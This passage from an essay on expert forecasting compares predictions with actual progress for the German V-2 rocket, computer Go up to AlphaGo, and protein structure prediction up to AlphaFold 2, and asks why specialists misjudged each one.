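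2. It would therefore be huge. The objects in the photographs seemed to be about 38 feet long and 7 feet across. A cylinder of that size holds about 1,460 cubic feet, and cordite weighs roughly 100 pounds per cubic foot, so the fuel alone could weigh 65 tons. It would also burn inside the body of the rocket, which would need thick steel walls to hold the pressure. Sandys's report put the total at 60 to 100 tons.

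3. Such a rocket would need a large launcher. A rocket wobbles while it is still moving slowly, and the usual remedy was a long tube or ramp to hold it straight until it had gathered speed. For a missile of this weight, the launcher would be massive and easy to see from the air, but nobody had identified one.

4. Setting off so much cordite would make a great flash. Swedish fishermen in the Baltic would have seen it, and nobody had reported one.

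5. The rocket was therefore probably a hoax. The Germans had left the objects in the open without camouflage, as they might if they wanted the British to photograph them, and the real secret was more likely a small pilotless aircraft.

Each conclusion was reasonable for a solid-fuel rocket, but the V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. Pumps forced the two liquids from their tanks into a combustion chamber. Only the chamber had to withstand the full pressure of burning, so the rest of the rocket could be light. The V-2 weighed nearly 13 tons at launch, about nine of which were fuel and oxygen, and its warhead weighed just under a ton. Gyroscopes moved vanes in the exhaust to keep the rocket steady as it rose, so it needed no tube or ramp. A crew could bring it by road and launch it from a platform of concrete or rough wooden sleepers, without a large cordite charge.

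A War Office paper of April 1943 had already relied on Cherwell's assumption about fuel without stating it, so readers could not see that there was anything to question. Oddly, the paper's estimates of nine and a half tons for the rocket and one and a quarter for the warhead were closer to the truth than most made over the next year. The assumption was not foolish in itself. In January 1932 Colonel Becker, who was in charge of rocket research for the German army, had reported that black powder was still the only practical propellant. His subordinate Walter Dornberger persuaded him to let work on liquid fuels continue, and in December 1934 two liquid-fuelled rockets rose nearly a mile and a half.

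Sources disagree about whether Cherwell considered liquid fuel at all. The official history traces his objections to the belief that the rocket weighed about sixty tons. The unsigned article says he thought nobody could control the gases from a liquid-fuelled rocket well enough to steer it. Wing Commander Hunt, in *Lost In Space*, writes that Cherwell was sure no single-stage liquid-fuelled rocket could reach 150 to 200 miles. If the last two are right, Cherwell considered liquid fuel and rejected it, though he had done no work in the field. By then the American Robert Goddard had launched a rocket with petrol and liquid oxygen, in 1926, and published a paper on liquid-fuelled rockets ten years later.

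### How Jones read the same evidence

Churchill then asked R. V. Jones, a physicist in Air Ministry intelligence and a former pupil of Cherwell's. Jones sided with Sandys, saying the case for the rocket was rather stronger than his 1940 case that radio beams were guiding German bombers, which had proved correct.

Jones had not worked out how the rocket functioned. Air Scientific Intelligence's *Miracle Weapons* (1943), a report from three days earlier, put the rocket's weight at 40 to 80 tons, at least three times too high. But the report relied on agents, prisoners and photographs, and concluded that together they established the rocket's existence "beyond doubt of 'planting'". Jones also confirmed that Peenemünde was one of Germany's two most important experimental stations. Sandys pointed out that a hoax there would have been absurd, because it would most likely have led to a heavy air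 raid on the station.

The two physicists had much the same facts but weighed them differently. Cherwell trusted his engineering more than the reports, so he looked for a reason the reports might be false. Jones thought so many separate sources were unlikely to be wrong in the same way, and he could accept that a rocket existed before anyone could explain how it worked. Some reports were certainly worthless. Hunt describes a captured tank specialist who told his interrogators of a 120-ton rocket with a range of up to 1,800 kilometres. Another prisoner said that the fuel was pure alcohol, which was close to the truth, but nobody had a good reason to believe him over the others.

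### How the dispute ended

The committee accepted that the rocket was probably real, and bombers attacked Peenemünde on the night of 17 August. The engineering question took longer to settle. Late that summer Isaac Lubbock, a British fuel expert, visited the United States and saw a liquid fuel of nitric acid and aniline, and pumps that could force such liquids into a combustion chamber. Within days of his return, he sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket with dimensions like those in the photographs.

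The army's scientific adviser said that Lubbock's news "completely altered the picture". Ten of the eleven members of a committee of scientists and technicians now agreed that a single-stage rocket of that size could carry a warhead of one to five tons for 200 miles. The eleventh, A. D. Crow, who was in charge of British rocket development, would accept only that a rocket with several stages might carry one to ten tons for 130 miles. Unlike Cherwell, an eminent scientist from another field, Crow was clearly a domain expert.

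The British changed their minds when they learned from an ally that liquid fuel could work, although German secrecy still hid which fuel the V-2 used. According to the official history, British scientists had paid little attention to liquid fuel before the war. Secrecy therefore contributed less to the mistake than the country's commitment to cordite.

Cherwell remained sceptical, and in October he predicted that after the war the rocket would turn out to have been "a mare's nest", meaning a discovery with nothing in it. By early winter, according to a despatch from the air defence commander in The Gazette, few people in responsible positions still doubted that the Germans had a rocket of some kind. Cherwell was right about the pilotless aircraft, however. The V-1 flying bomb reached England in June 1944, before the rocket did. He also doubted that Germany would put so much effort into such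 an inefficient weapon, and his judgement of the rocket's value was sound. Hunt concludes that the V-2 had no appreciable effect on the outcome of the war.

People who believed in the rocket made large errors in the other direction. They kept the solid-fuel theory's estimates of its weight and its ten-ton warhead even after they accepted that it used liquid fuel. In November 1943 the minister of aircraft production reported that a rocket of 60 to 70 tons was possible, and his scientists still insisted that it would need a mortar or some other extra push to start. *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development* (1943) had said that the firing sites would probably have railway lines and turntables. Intelligence staff wasted months looking for launchers that did not exist. Using the ten-ton figure, officials calculated that a month of bombardment might in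 theory kill 108,000 people, and in July 1944 the home secretary urged the evacuation of a million Londoners.

One V-2 crashed in Sweden and another in Poland, and the British obtained the remains of both. That summer, Jones and others used the remains, photographs, captured documents and information from prisoners to establish that the warhead weighed about one ton and that the rocket needed only a small concrete pad for launch. On 7 September Sandys announced that the battle of London was over. His reasons were that the Allies had overrun the V-1 sites in France and, he believed, every place from which a rocket could reach the city. The next day a German crew launched a V-2 from a mobile position in The Hague, and it killed three people in Chiswick, in west London.

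## Forecasts against measured progress: computer Go

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London company DeepMind, beat Fan Hui, the European champion at the board game Go, by five games to none. DeepMind announced the win three months later. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that this win came "a decade before many experts thought possible".

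The evidence that experts thought a win was at least a decade away is thin. Silver and colleagues cite three sources, two of them from 2000 and 2002. Anyone who said in 2002 that a win over a professional was at least ten years off was right, since it took thirteen. Only the forecast in the third source, a 2014 *Wired* article, could count as a mistake. But Go has an advantage over flight or rockets as a test case, because programs played rated games against people for years, so anyone can compare the forecasts with the ratings.

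### Why computers played Go badly

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible games. The same calculation for chess, with 35 legal moves at each turn and 80 moves in a game, gives about 10^124. No computer can search that many games in either case, so size alone doesn't explain why computers beat the best humans at chess so much earlier. In 1997, the year a computer beat the world chess champion, the leading Go program played three young Taiwanese trainees. According to *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, it beat two of them, but only with a head start of eleven stones.

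The bigger obstacle was judging a position. A chess program looks some moves ahead and then scores the result with a formula, which can begin by counting the pieces. In Go all the stones are alike, and whether a group is strong or doomed may depend on a fight still many moves away. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, recall that many researchers had concluded that no program could learn such a scoring function.

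From 2006, programmers avoided the need for a formula for a good position by using Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by the results of simulated games. It became the standard method. The program builds a tree of possible moves and runs thousands of simulated games through it. In each simulation it follows the moves that have won most often so far, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it plays the game out with quick, partly random moves and uses the result to update the win rate of every move along the path. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has tried most often.

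The method took programs to strong amateur level and let them benefit from faster computers, which had helped Go programs very little between about 2000 and 2006. Its weakness was that the simulated games used quick, partly random moves, which are a poor guide to a position that depends on one long, exact sequence.

### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added deep neural networks to guide it. DeepMind trained a policy network, which proposes moves, on 30 million positions from games people played online on the KGS Go Server. It learned to predict the human player's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games.

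The researchers next trained a value network, which estimates who will win from a position. They first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. They solved this by training it on 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play. The value network was then nearly as accurate as playing the game out many times with the improved policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

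During a game, AlphaGo's search follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the move's average result so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. An untried move with a P of 30% gets thirty times the bonus of an untried move with a P of 1%. After 29 tries, the likelier move's bonus has fallen to the same level as the other's, and the search begins to try the less likely move. AlphaGo scores each new position by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of one quick simulated game. It played better with this average than with either score alone.

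### The dated forecasts

In June 2012, at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, someone asked a panel when computers would beat the best people at Go. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system and had built chess computers, answered first. He recalled that around 1980 everyone but him at a computer chess championship had been far too optimistic about chess. Thompson had predicted a win over the human champion by 2011, which was too pessimistic by fourteen years. The moderator then asked for a show of hands, counting down from 90 years in steps of ten. Some people raised their hands at ten years, but only one man did when the moderator asked who expected less than ten, and the audience laughed. The man's reason, progress in analysing facial expressions, had little to do with Go programs.

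The poll is weaker evidence than it looks. "Ten years" could mean "in about ten years" or "within ten years", and people who meant the latter may have lowered their hands when the moderator asked for less. Many of the audience never raised a hand. Counting down from 90 and Thompson's warning both encouraged high answers. The meeting had invited more than thirty winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, but few of those present can have worked on Go. Most therefore fit the earlier category of eminent scientists from another field.

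Rémi Coulom was a domain expert who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial Go programs. In May 2014 he told *Wired* that a win without a handicap was perhaps ten years away. In his book *Superintelligence*, published that year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs had been gaining about one dan, or rank, a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

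Other specialists expected it sooner. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength and concluded that programs would pass the best humans in four years. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said it would take five years at most. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) suggested no date but were hopeful about the existing method in *Go-bot, Go*, an article for engineers subtitled "AIs may use randomness to finally master this ancient game of strategy". Martin Müller had also written the 2002 survey that Silver and colleagues cite for the forecast of a decade.

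| Date | Forecaster | Year implied | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Yamashita | 2015 | One year early |
| June 2012 | Most hands at the Turing centenary | 2022 or later | At least six years late |
| May 2014 | Coulom | About 2024 | Eight years late |
| 2014 | Bostrom | About 2024 | Eight years late |
| Early 2015 | Bowling | 2020 at the latest | Correct |

### What the trend implied in 2012

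Go ranks are convenient for extrapolation because they correspond to handicaps. One amateur dan is worth about one stone, so a 5 dan player should have an even chance against a 6 dan player if given one free move at the start. Professionals have their own dan ranks, which are much closer together. The graphs of program strength treat each professional rank as a third of a stone, which makes the highest, 9 dan, equal to a hypothetical amateur 9 dan.

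In June 2012 the program Zen was rated about 5 dan on KGS in ordinary-speed games. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that Zen had been gaining close to one dan a year. At that rate, it would gain the four stones it needed to reach the top in 2016, or in 2017 on a more cautious estimate of five stones. Zen beat the professional Takemiya with a four-stone handicap in March 2012, which supports the estimate. The ratings could easily be wrong by a stone or two, which would move the date by a year or two.

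AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* records that it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. The simplest extrapolation from 2012 was therefore about right. Someone in the audience at the Turing centenary would have had to assume that the rate of progress was about to halve to get ten years or more from the same starting point. More likely, they didn't know the ratings and so hadn't extrapolated the trend.

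Bostrom cited the trend, but his date does not follow from it if ranks are converted into stones. He could have arrived at a decade by counting every professional rank as a full step. Amateur 5 dan is a little over one step below professional 1 dan, and professional 9 dan is eight steps higher, so the climb would take about nine years at one step a year. The ranks were easy to misread, and Bostrom may have counted this way, or he may simply have allowed for slower progress near the top.

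### Progress slowed after 2012

Coulom has a better excuse, because by 2014 the trend had changed. Zen also played fast games on KGS, which suit computers, and its best rating there rose as follows:

| Date | Zen's best rank on KGS |
|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 1 dan |
| August 2010 | 3 dan |
| June 2011 | 5 dan |
| March 2012 | 6 dan |
| January 2016 | 7 dan |

Zen gained five ranks in three years and then one in almost four.

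Go players who followed the programs, and so knew the trend best, did not expect this. In a 2011 forum poll, *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, half of the 30 voters thought a program would reach 6 dan in six months to a year, and it took about nine months. Most voters were too optimistic in the next poll, by yoyoma (2012) in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, which asked about 7 dan. Of 27 voters, 22 expected it within two years, but it took three years and ten months. Nobody had chosen the three-to-five-year option.

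A few of them saw why the trend might not continue. One wrote that further progress depended on "another 'breakthrough'". Another found it hard to imagine a Monte Carlo program playing like a strong professional, citing a famous move whose value became clear only after a sequence of 21 moves. He still expected progress in the short term, but suggested that programmers would eventually need some kind of hybrid.

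Matches against professionals show the same slowdown. Every March from 2013, the two best programs from a tournament in Japan each played a top-ranked professional. *Densei matches* lists the results. With four handicap stones, programs won one of two games in both 2013 and 2014. In 2015 one program won with four stones and another lost with three. Zen won with three in March 2016, a week after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol without a handicap. The gap between these programs and the best professionals had shrunk by about one stone since Zen beat Takemiya four years earlier.

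At that rate the remaining three stones would have taken twelve more years, so ten years was a reasonable forecast for Monte Carlo search as it stood in 2014. Coulom's error therefore passes the test for the third explanation, that the breakthrough came from a new method. The 2012 audience's error fails that test because they forecast slower progress than the old method was already making.

The slowdown also makes the 2012 extrapolation look less impressive. It gave the right date because two errors cancelled out. Forecasters who extended the trend did not foresee that the old method would stall, or that a new one would then make up for the lost progress.

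### Neural networks before AlphaGo

Researchers had been training neural networks to play Go since 1994, so the method was not very new. In 2008 Ilya Sutskever and a colleague trained a network to predict expert moves. It got 35% of them right but could not play at any reasonable level. These networks were small, with one hidden layer between the input and the output.

In December 2014 two groups independently published results from much deeper neural networks. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, by Clark and Storkey (2014) in Edinburgh, described an eight-layer network that predicted 44% of expert moves. Maddison and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, reached 55% with twelve layers, about the same as a strong amateur who tried the task. Their network then played whole games by always choosing the move it rated most probable, without looking ahead. It beat GNU Go, a traditional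 program, in 97% of games. It won almost half its games against Pachi, a good Monte Carlo program, when Pachi ran 10,000 simulations per move, but only 11% when Pachi ran 100,000.

The clearest warning came from comparing networks of different sizes. A small three-layer network predicted 37.5% of moves and beat GNU Go in 3% of games, so most of the improvement came from making the network larger. The researchers noted that their largest network had not begun to overfit, or memorise its examples, and suggested that further gains were possible. Adding a simple tree search produced a program that beat the network alone in 87% of games. An expert who read this paper in December 2014 knew most of AlphaGo's eventual design, except for the value network and the scale. This fits Sutton's view, in "The Bitter Lesson", that general methods win once they get enough computation.

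All the pessimistic forecasts in the table predate these papers, and the only later forecast, Bowling's, was correct. Programmers also responded to the results. A small team at Facebook built a program with neural networks that rose two or three ranks within months, to a solid 5 dan. Zen's developers reportedly added neural networks too, and the program reached 7 dan on 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind's announcement.

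### Insiders at a new address

DeepMind's team were outsiders in computer Go because of who employed them. Most Go programs were written by one or two people or by a university group. Zen, for example, was written by a single programmer in Japan who used the pseudonym Yamato. AlphaGo had a team of fifteen to twenty people and the use of Google's computers.

AlphaGo's leading researchers were insiders by training, and several had helped to develop the incumbent method that they made obsolete. David Silver had published on computer Go since at least 2007, when he and Sylvain Gelly improved MoGo, the first strong Monte Carlo program, and he later wrote about the game with Müller. Aja Huang, the strong amateur against whom Maddison and colleagues compared their network, had published research on Monte Carlo search in Go, some of it with Müller. Thore Graepel had worked on predicting expert moves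 in 2006, and Sutskever, a co-author, had built the 2008 network.

Specialists did not discount the result for coming from a company, either. When Huang announced it on the mailing list for Go programmers, Yamato replied, "It must be a 9d!" Another programmer who worked on Zen called the value network an interesting idea and the power of the cloud surprising. The outsider explanation fails here, except that forecasters who thought of computer Go as a hobby for individuals may not have considered what would happen if a large company took it up.

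Secrecy explains little more, because Coulom and Bostrom made their forecasts more than a year before DeepMind played Fan Hui on 5–9 October 2015. A University of Alberta course timeline calls this a "secret match", and Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, announced the result on 27 January. Anyone who said in those sixteen weeks that no program could beat a professional was wrong through no fault of their own.

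Experts changed their minds quickly once they had the result. Conn (2016) collected reactions the next day in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* Francesca Rossi of IBM said that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon". Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, could no longer predict with confidence that people would stay ahead for long, and Bart Selman thought superhuman play was now quite likely within reach. Just before the match with Lee Sedol, the estimated chance that AlphaGo would win was about 65% on two public forecasting sites. Some people still underestimated AlphaGo, including Yudkowsky, who generally expects AI to improve quickly but lost money betting that AlphaGo would improve more slowly than it did.

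### How large the surprise was

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued soon after the announcement that people had overstated the surprise. Nobody had rigorously surveyed expert opinion on Go, and the forecasts journalists quoted were a biased selection. Brundage had said publicly before the announcement that Coulom was too pessimistic. About a year earlier, according to the game programmer Alex Champandard, a gathering of game AI specialists had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar organization could speed up progress.

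Brundage's other argument was about resources. AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui, far more than any earlier Go program. In DeepMind's own tests, the program's Elo rating rose from around 2,200 on the smallest hardware to well over 3,000 on the largest. A gap of 230 points gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning and corresponds to about one amateur dan, so hardware alone added more than three ranks. Comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone therefore meant comparing what a large company could do with what one person could. Brundage thought AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the trend, but that a forecaster should have expected some jump once somebody spent this much money and effort.

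The jump was still very large. Even the version of AlphaGo that ran on one machine won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen after giving them four free moves. That handicap is worth about three and a half ranks, and a 77% win rate adds almost one more, so AlphaGo was about 4.4 ranks stronger than Crazy Stone. By the same calculation, it was about 4.9 ranks stronger than Zen. A gap of that size is more than four years of progress at one rank a year, and more than sixteen years at the pace of 2012 to 2016.

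More computing power could not have given the old method such a lead. Grace's figures suggest that doubling a Monte Carlo program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, and less with each further doubling. A lead of 4.4 ranks is about 1,000 points, so Crazy Stone would have needed at least ten doublings, or a thousand times the computing power. Spreading AlphaGo over many machines gave it only about one extra rank. Brundage was right, though, that AlphaGo's rivals had already begun to improve. If the Zen that AlphaGo played was about 5 dan, as yoyoma guessed, then the 7 dan version of January 2016 had made up about two of the five ranks, on a machine with just 24 processor cores.

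Those who doubt that the jump was a real break in progress also point out that a monthly graph of AlphaGo's strength inside DeepMind might have been quite smooth. They may well be right, but no outside forecaster had that graph. Developers also had little commercial reason to build a strong Go program, and *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the question of whether the jump would have happened in a field with a commercial incentive. With more money in Go, someone might have tried large networks earlier, and programs would have improved in smaller steps.

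Other teams caught up quickly after DeepMind published its method. Zen added a value network and reached 8 dan on KGS, as its followers noted in *Zen19K 8d*. In March 2017, Zen's successor and a program called FineArt each beat the Japanese professional Ichiriki Ryo without a handicap. Programs other than AlphaGo had needed four years to reduce the handicap from four stones to three, but they eliminated the remaining three stones in one year.

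## Forecasts against measured progress: protein structure prediction

After Go, DeepMind turned to predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, a problem biochemists had worked on for half a century. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist with a competing program, published a forecast of the field's progress in December 2018. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 exceeded his forecast two years later, and he then wrote a second essay on what he had got wrong.

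### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most proteins work only once folded into the right three-dimensional shape. Christian Anfinsen, who shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that the sequence of amino acids determines the shape, so a computer should be able to work out the shape from the sequence. It can't try every possible shape, though. Helliwell, in *DeepMind and CASP14*, recalls Cyrus Levinthal's 1969 observation that a chain can bend into an astronomical number of them. Laboratories could read sequences easily, but finding a single shape by experiment, usually by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, could take years.

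In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but their methods did poorly on new proteins. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, suggest that some of them had been "predicting" structures they already knew. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others therefore started a blind test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have found but not published, or will soon find. Teams receive only the sequences and usually have three weeks to submit models. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures, without knowing which team made which model. An assessor of the second contest joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed", meaning that predictions now had some chance of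 success.

The main score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A program lays the model over the real structure and measures how far the central carbon atom of each amino acid is from its correct place. The score is the average of the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct places. An ångström (Å) is a ten-millionth of a millimetre. If the percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70. Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors in 2020, give a rough guide to what the scores mean. The line for 90 comes from the organisers' 2020 press release, which Helliwell quotes.

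| GDT_TS | Quality of the model |
|---|---|
| About 20 | Largely random |
| About 50 | Right overall shape |
| About 70 | Right overall shape and mostly right locally |
| Above 80 | Details increasingly right |
| Above 90 | Remaining differences about the size of experimental error |
| Above 95 | As accurate as a model built from experimental data |

The last points are the hardest to get. A model with every atom 3 Å out of place scores 50, and one with every atom 1.5 Å out of place scores 75. To score above 75, a team has to place some atoms within 1 Å of their true positions.

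### From templates to co-evolution

In the early contests, predictors' only reliable source of information was the known structure of a related protein, which they used as a template. Better search programs found increasingly distant relatives but did not help with proteins that had no known relative. Physics-based simulations had some success with small proteins but failed with larger ones. According to Lupas and colleagues, the resulting standstill lasted from the fifth contest, in 2002, to the twelfth, in 2016.

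The solution was to infer which amino acids touch from how they change together across related proteins, an old idea that nobody had been able to make work. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one and helps hold the protein together. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may fold properly only if another mutation reverses the other. Two positions that have changed together in many related proteins are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. Researchers looked for such pairs from the 1990s on, but they examined each pair separately, which produced many false contacts. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even if they don't touch.

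From about 2010, a method called direct coupling analysis could separate direct contacts from indirect ones by analyzing all the pairs of positions in a protein at once. It needed many related sequences, which most of the hard proteins in the 2014 contest lacked, and it did not prove useful until 2016.

That year Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago published *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* (2016). Others had already tried deep learning on the problem, with poor results. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, a review, explains that the earlier networks predicted whether each pair of amino acids was in contact from a small window of amino acids around it. Xu's group used a much deeper network, of a type developed for image recognition, and gave it data on all the pairs at once, so that evidence from one part of the protein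 could correct errors in another. AlQuraishi later called this the first real impact of deep learning on the field.

### AlphaFold in 2018

These networks predicted only whether two amino acids were in contact, which usually meant within 8 Å of each other. The next step was to predict the distance between them. Xu's group released a paper on this a few weeks before the results of the 2018 contest, and some specialists expected Xu to win. DeepMind, entering for the first time, seems to have had the same idea independently.

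Xu's program used only the most probable distance for each pair. AlphaFold kept the probability of every distance and combined these probabilities into a single function that was lower for more likely shapes. It then adjusted the chain step by step to minimize the function. The team had started with more complicated folding procedures and discovered only halfway through the contest that this simple one was enough. AlphaFold came first, though it had the best model for only about a third of the targets. On hard targets, the best scores rose from around 40 in 2016 to over 60.

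AlQuraishi (2018) estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that the field had made almost two contests' worth of progress at once. He thought this was because AlphaFold had in effect achieved both halves of an improvement, while two other groups had each achieved only one. Xu's group predicted distances well but used a simple method to fold the chain. Yang Zhang's group, which came second, predicted only contacts but had a sophisticated folding program.

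### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

DeepMind first tried to improve this system but "hit the wall", according to team leader John Jumper. Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* reports that the team then designed a different network. Earlier programs had reduced the related sequences to statistics about pairs, but AlphaFold 2 works on the sequences themselves. It uses attention, a technique from language processing that lets a network learn which parts of its input matter most for each decision. One part of the network, the Evoformer, repeatedly compares the sequences with a developing table of how the amino acids relate in space. Another part turns the result into a three-dimensional structure. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a 2025 review, adds that the program feeds its output back in three times to refine it.

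DeepMind also trained the whole system on the accuracy of the final structure. A network that predicts distances can produce a set that is impossible in space, such as 5 Å from A to B, 5 Å from B to C, and 20 Å from A to C. A separate program then has to find a structure that fits those distances as closely as possible. A network that outputs the structure directly has to learn to avoid such contradictions.

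AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. A score that high requires about 70% of the atoms to be within 1 Å of their measured positions, even if all the others are within 2 Å. AlphaFold 2 produced the best model for 88 of 97 targets. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next-best models scored below 60.

The assessors knew the team only as group 427. In August 2020 one of them, Nick Grishin, said that the group was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory ruled out cheating by testing the group's model on a membrane protein whose structure nobody knew. The laboratory had been unable to interpret its X-ray data on the protein for almost a decade, but with the model it had the structure in half an hour.

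### What AlQuraishi had expected

In a 2018 essay, AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend continued, with AlphaFold's result included, the field might get the overall shape of proteins right in about four years, with a mean score of about 85, but that there was no real reason to believe it would continue without new conceptual breakthroughs. After the 2020 contest, he wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020) that in 2018 he had also expected the median error to reach 4 Å by 2022, and scores to pass 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. The 4 Å error is a root-mean-square deviation, a kind of average distance between predicted and true positions in which large errors count most.

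| Forecast | When he wrote it down | Expected date | Result in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of about 85 | 2018 | 2022 | Slightly below 90 |
| Median error of 4 Å | 2020, from memory | 2022 | 1.6 Å |
| Most scores above 90 | 2020, from memory | Late 2020s | About two-thirds of targets |

His published forecast was about two years too slow, although he made it for hard targets and the mean in the table covers all targets. His forecast about scores above 90, which he admits he never published, was too slow by most of a decade. His memory of it is probably reliable because it makes him look worse. When people on Twitter were quoting the 2018 essay as a correct prediction, he replied that he "most certainly had not" predicted the result.

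The 1.6 Å median is less certain than the scores. *CASP14*, a blog post by an Oxford doctoral student who attended the conference, used the contest's files and found only 36% of AlphaFold 2's models below 2 Å, which puts the median above 2 Å. The difference may come from how each calculation handled flexible loops and loose ends, because a few badly placed atoms can raise this kind of average a lot.

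Other specialists were surprised too. Janet Thornton, a former assessor, said she had begun to think that nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. The Oxford student had chosen the topic for a doctorate assuming that a solution was years away. AlQuraishi heard before the conference that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, but still guessed a median score of about 80.

### Why the forecast was too slow

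The best scores on hard targets had just risen about 20 points, from 40 to 60. Another rise of that size would have brought them to about 80 in 2020, close to what AlphaFold 2 achieved on the hardest targets. AlQuraishi's forecast of 85 by 2022 implies a rise of only about 12 points per contest, so he expected progress to slow.

He had good reasons. Combining two halves of an improvement was a one-time gain, and he noted that DeepMind's entry into the field was also a one-time event. The networks learn from known protein structures, and new ones were not appearing any faster. He also thought that getting the details right might require detailed physical simulation. He seems to have been right about the 2018 method, since DeepMind's team could not improve it much further.

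The other teams' results show roughly what would have happened without AlphaFold 2. Zhang's group and David Baker's group in Seattle entered the 2020 contest with systems that used many of the ideas behind the first AlphaFold. Based on the second-best group's results, AlQuraishi thought his forecast of 4 Å by 2022 would have been about right. His forecast was therefore reasonable for the existing method, but it failed because a new one arrived.

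Unlike most experts overtaken by a new method, AlQuraishi had helped to invent it. He had built the first program that predicted structure from sequence with a single trainable network, and entered it in the 2018 contest. It did badly, mainly because it made little use of related sequences. He had also spent two years on networks that operate directly on atoms in space, as part of AlphaFold 2 does. He knew several of the components but not how soon someone would make them work together. In 2020 he wrote that before a scientific problem is solved, nobody can tell whether the solution will take a year, a decade or a century.

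Many colleagues had objected to his single network because it folded the protein directly, without searching through many candidate shapes. He thought most people were so used to the two-stage approach of predicting contacts and then running a complex folding program that they could not see it as unnecessary. He was a specialist like them, so they were objecting to the method rather than to an outsider.

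### How far DeepMind was an outsider

AlQuraishi called DeepMind "a complete outsider to the field", and put its 2018 team at about ten researchers, most of them experts in machine learning. But although the company was new to the field, Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, was not. He had a doctorate in theoretical chemistry from the University of Chicago, where he had simulated proteins. He and Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker.

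The system also depended on decades of academic work. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 structures, most of them from academic laboratories. Universities also produced the idea of inferring contacts within a protein from related sequences, and the software for finding those sequences.

The assessors judged the models blind, so experts had little opportunity to discount the evidence because of its source. Experts accepted the result almost at once, and AlQuraishi found that the specialists whose own research it threatened agreed more about its importance than people in other fields did. Academics had been somewhat condescending in 2018, consoling themselves that AlphaFold's ideas were not radically new and crediting its success to the wealth of Google's parent company. This may have made them less ready for a second large advance from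 the same team.

### Secrets between contests

AlQuraishi blamed secrecy for slowing the field. Academic groups usually kept their discoveries to themselves until each contest was over, so they learned from one another only once every two years. Machine learning researchers, by contrast, typically shared results every few months. AlQuraishi thought Xu's and Zhang's groups together knew enough before the 2018 contest to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold.

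Secrecy does not explain his forecast, however, because DeepMind had not yet built AlphaFold 2 in December 2018. The company's private progress over the next two years prevented outsiders from revising their expectations, and anyone who repeated the 2018 forecast in the autumn of 2020 was relying on old information.

DeepMind disclosed less in 2020 than it had in 2018. AlQuraishi said that its 2020 presentation "barely resembled a methods talk", whereas in 2018 DeepMind had told other groups enough to reproduce its results quickly. Even then, Helliwell points out, the code it released for the first AlphaFold could predict only the proteins in the 2018 contest, because DeepMind had not included the software that prepared the inputs. The lack of detail in the 2020 presentation can't have caused the surprise, since the scores were already public, and DeepMind published the full method in *Nature*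 the following year.

### Universities, drug companies and computers

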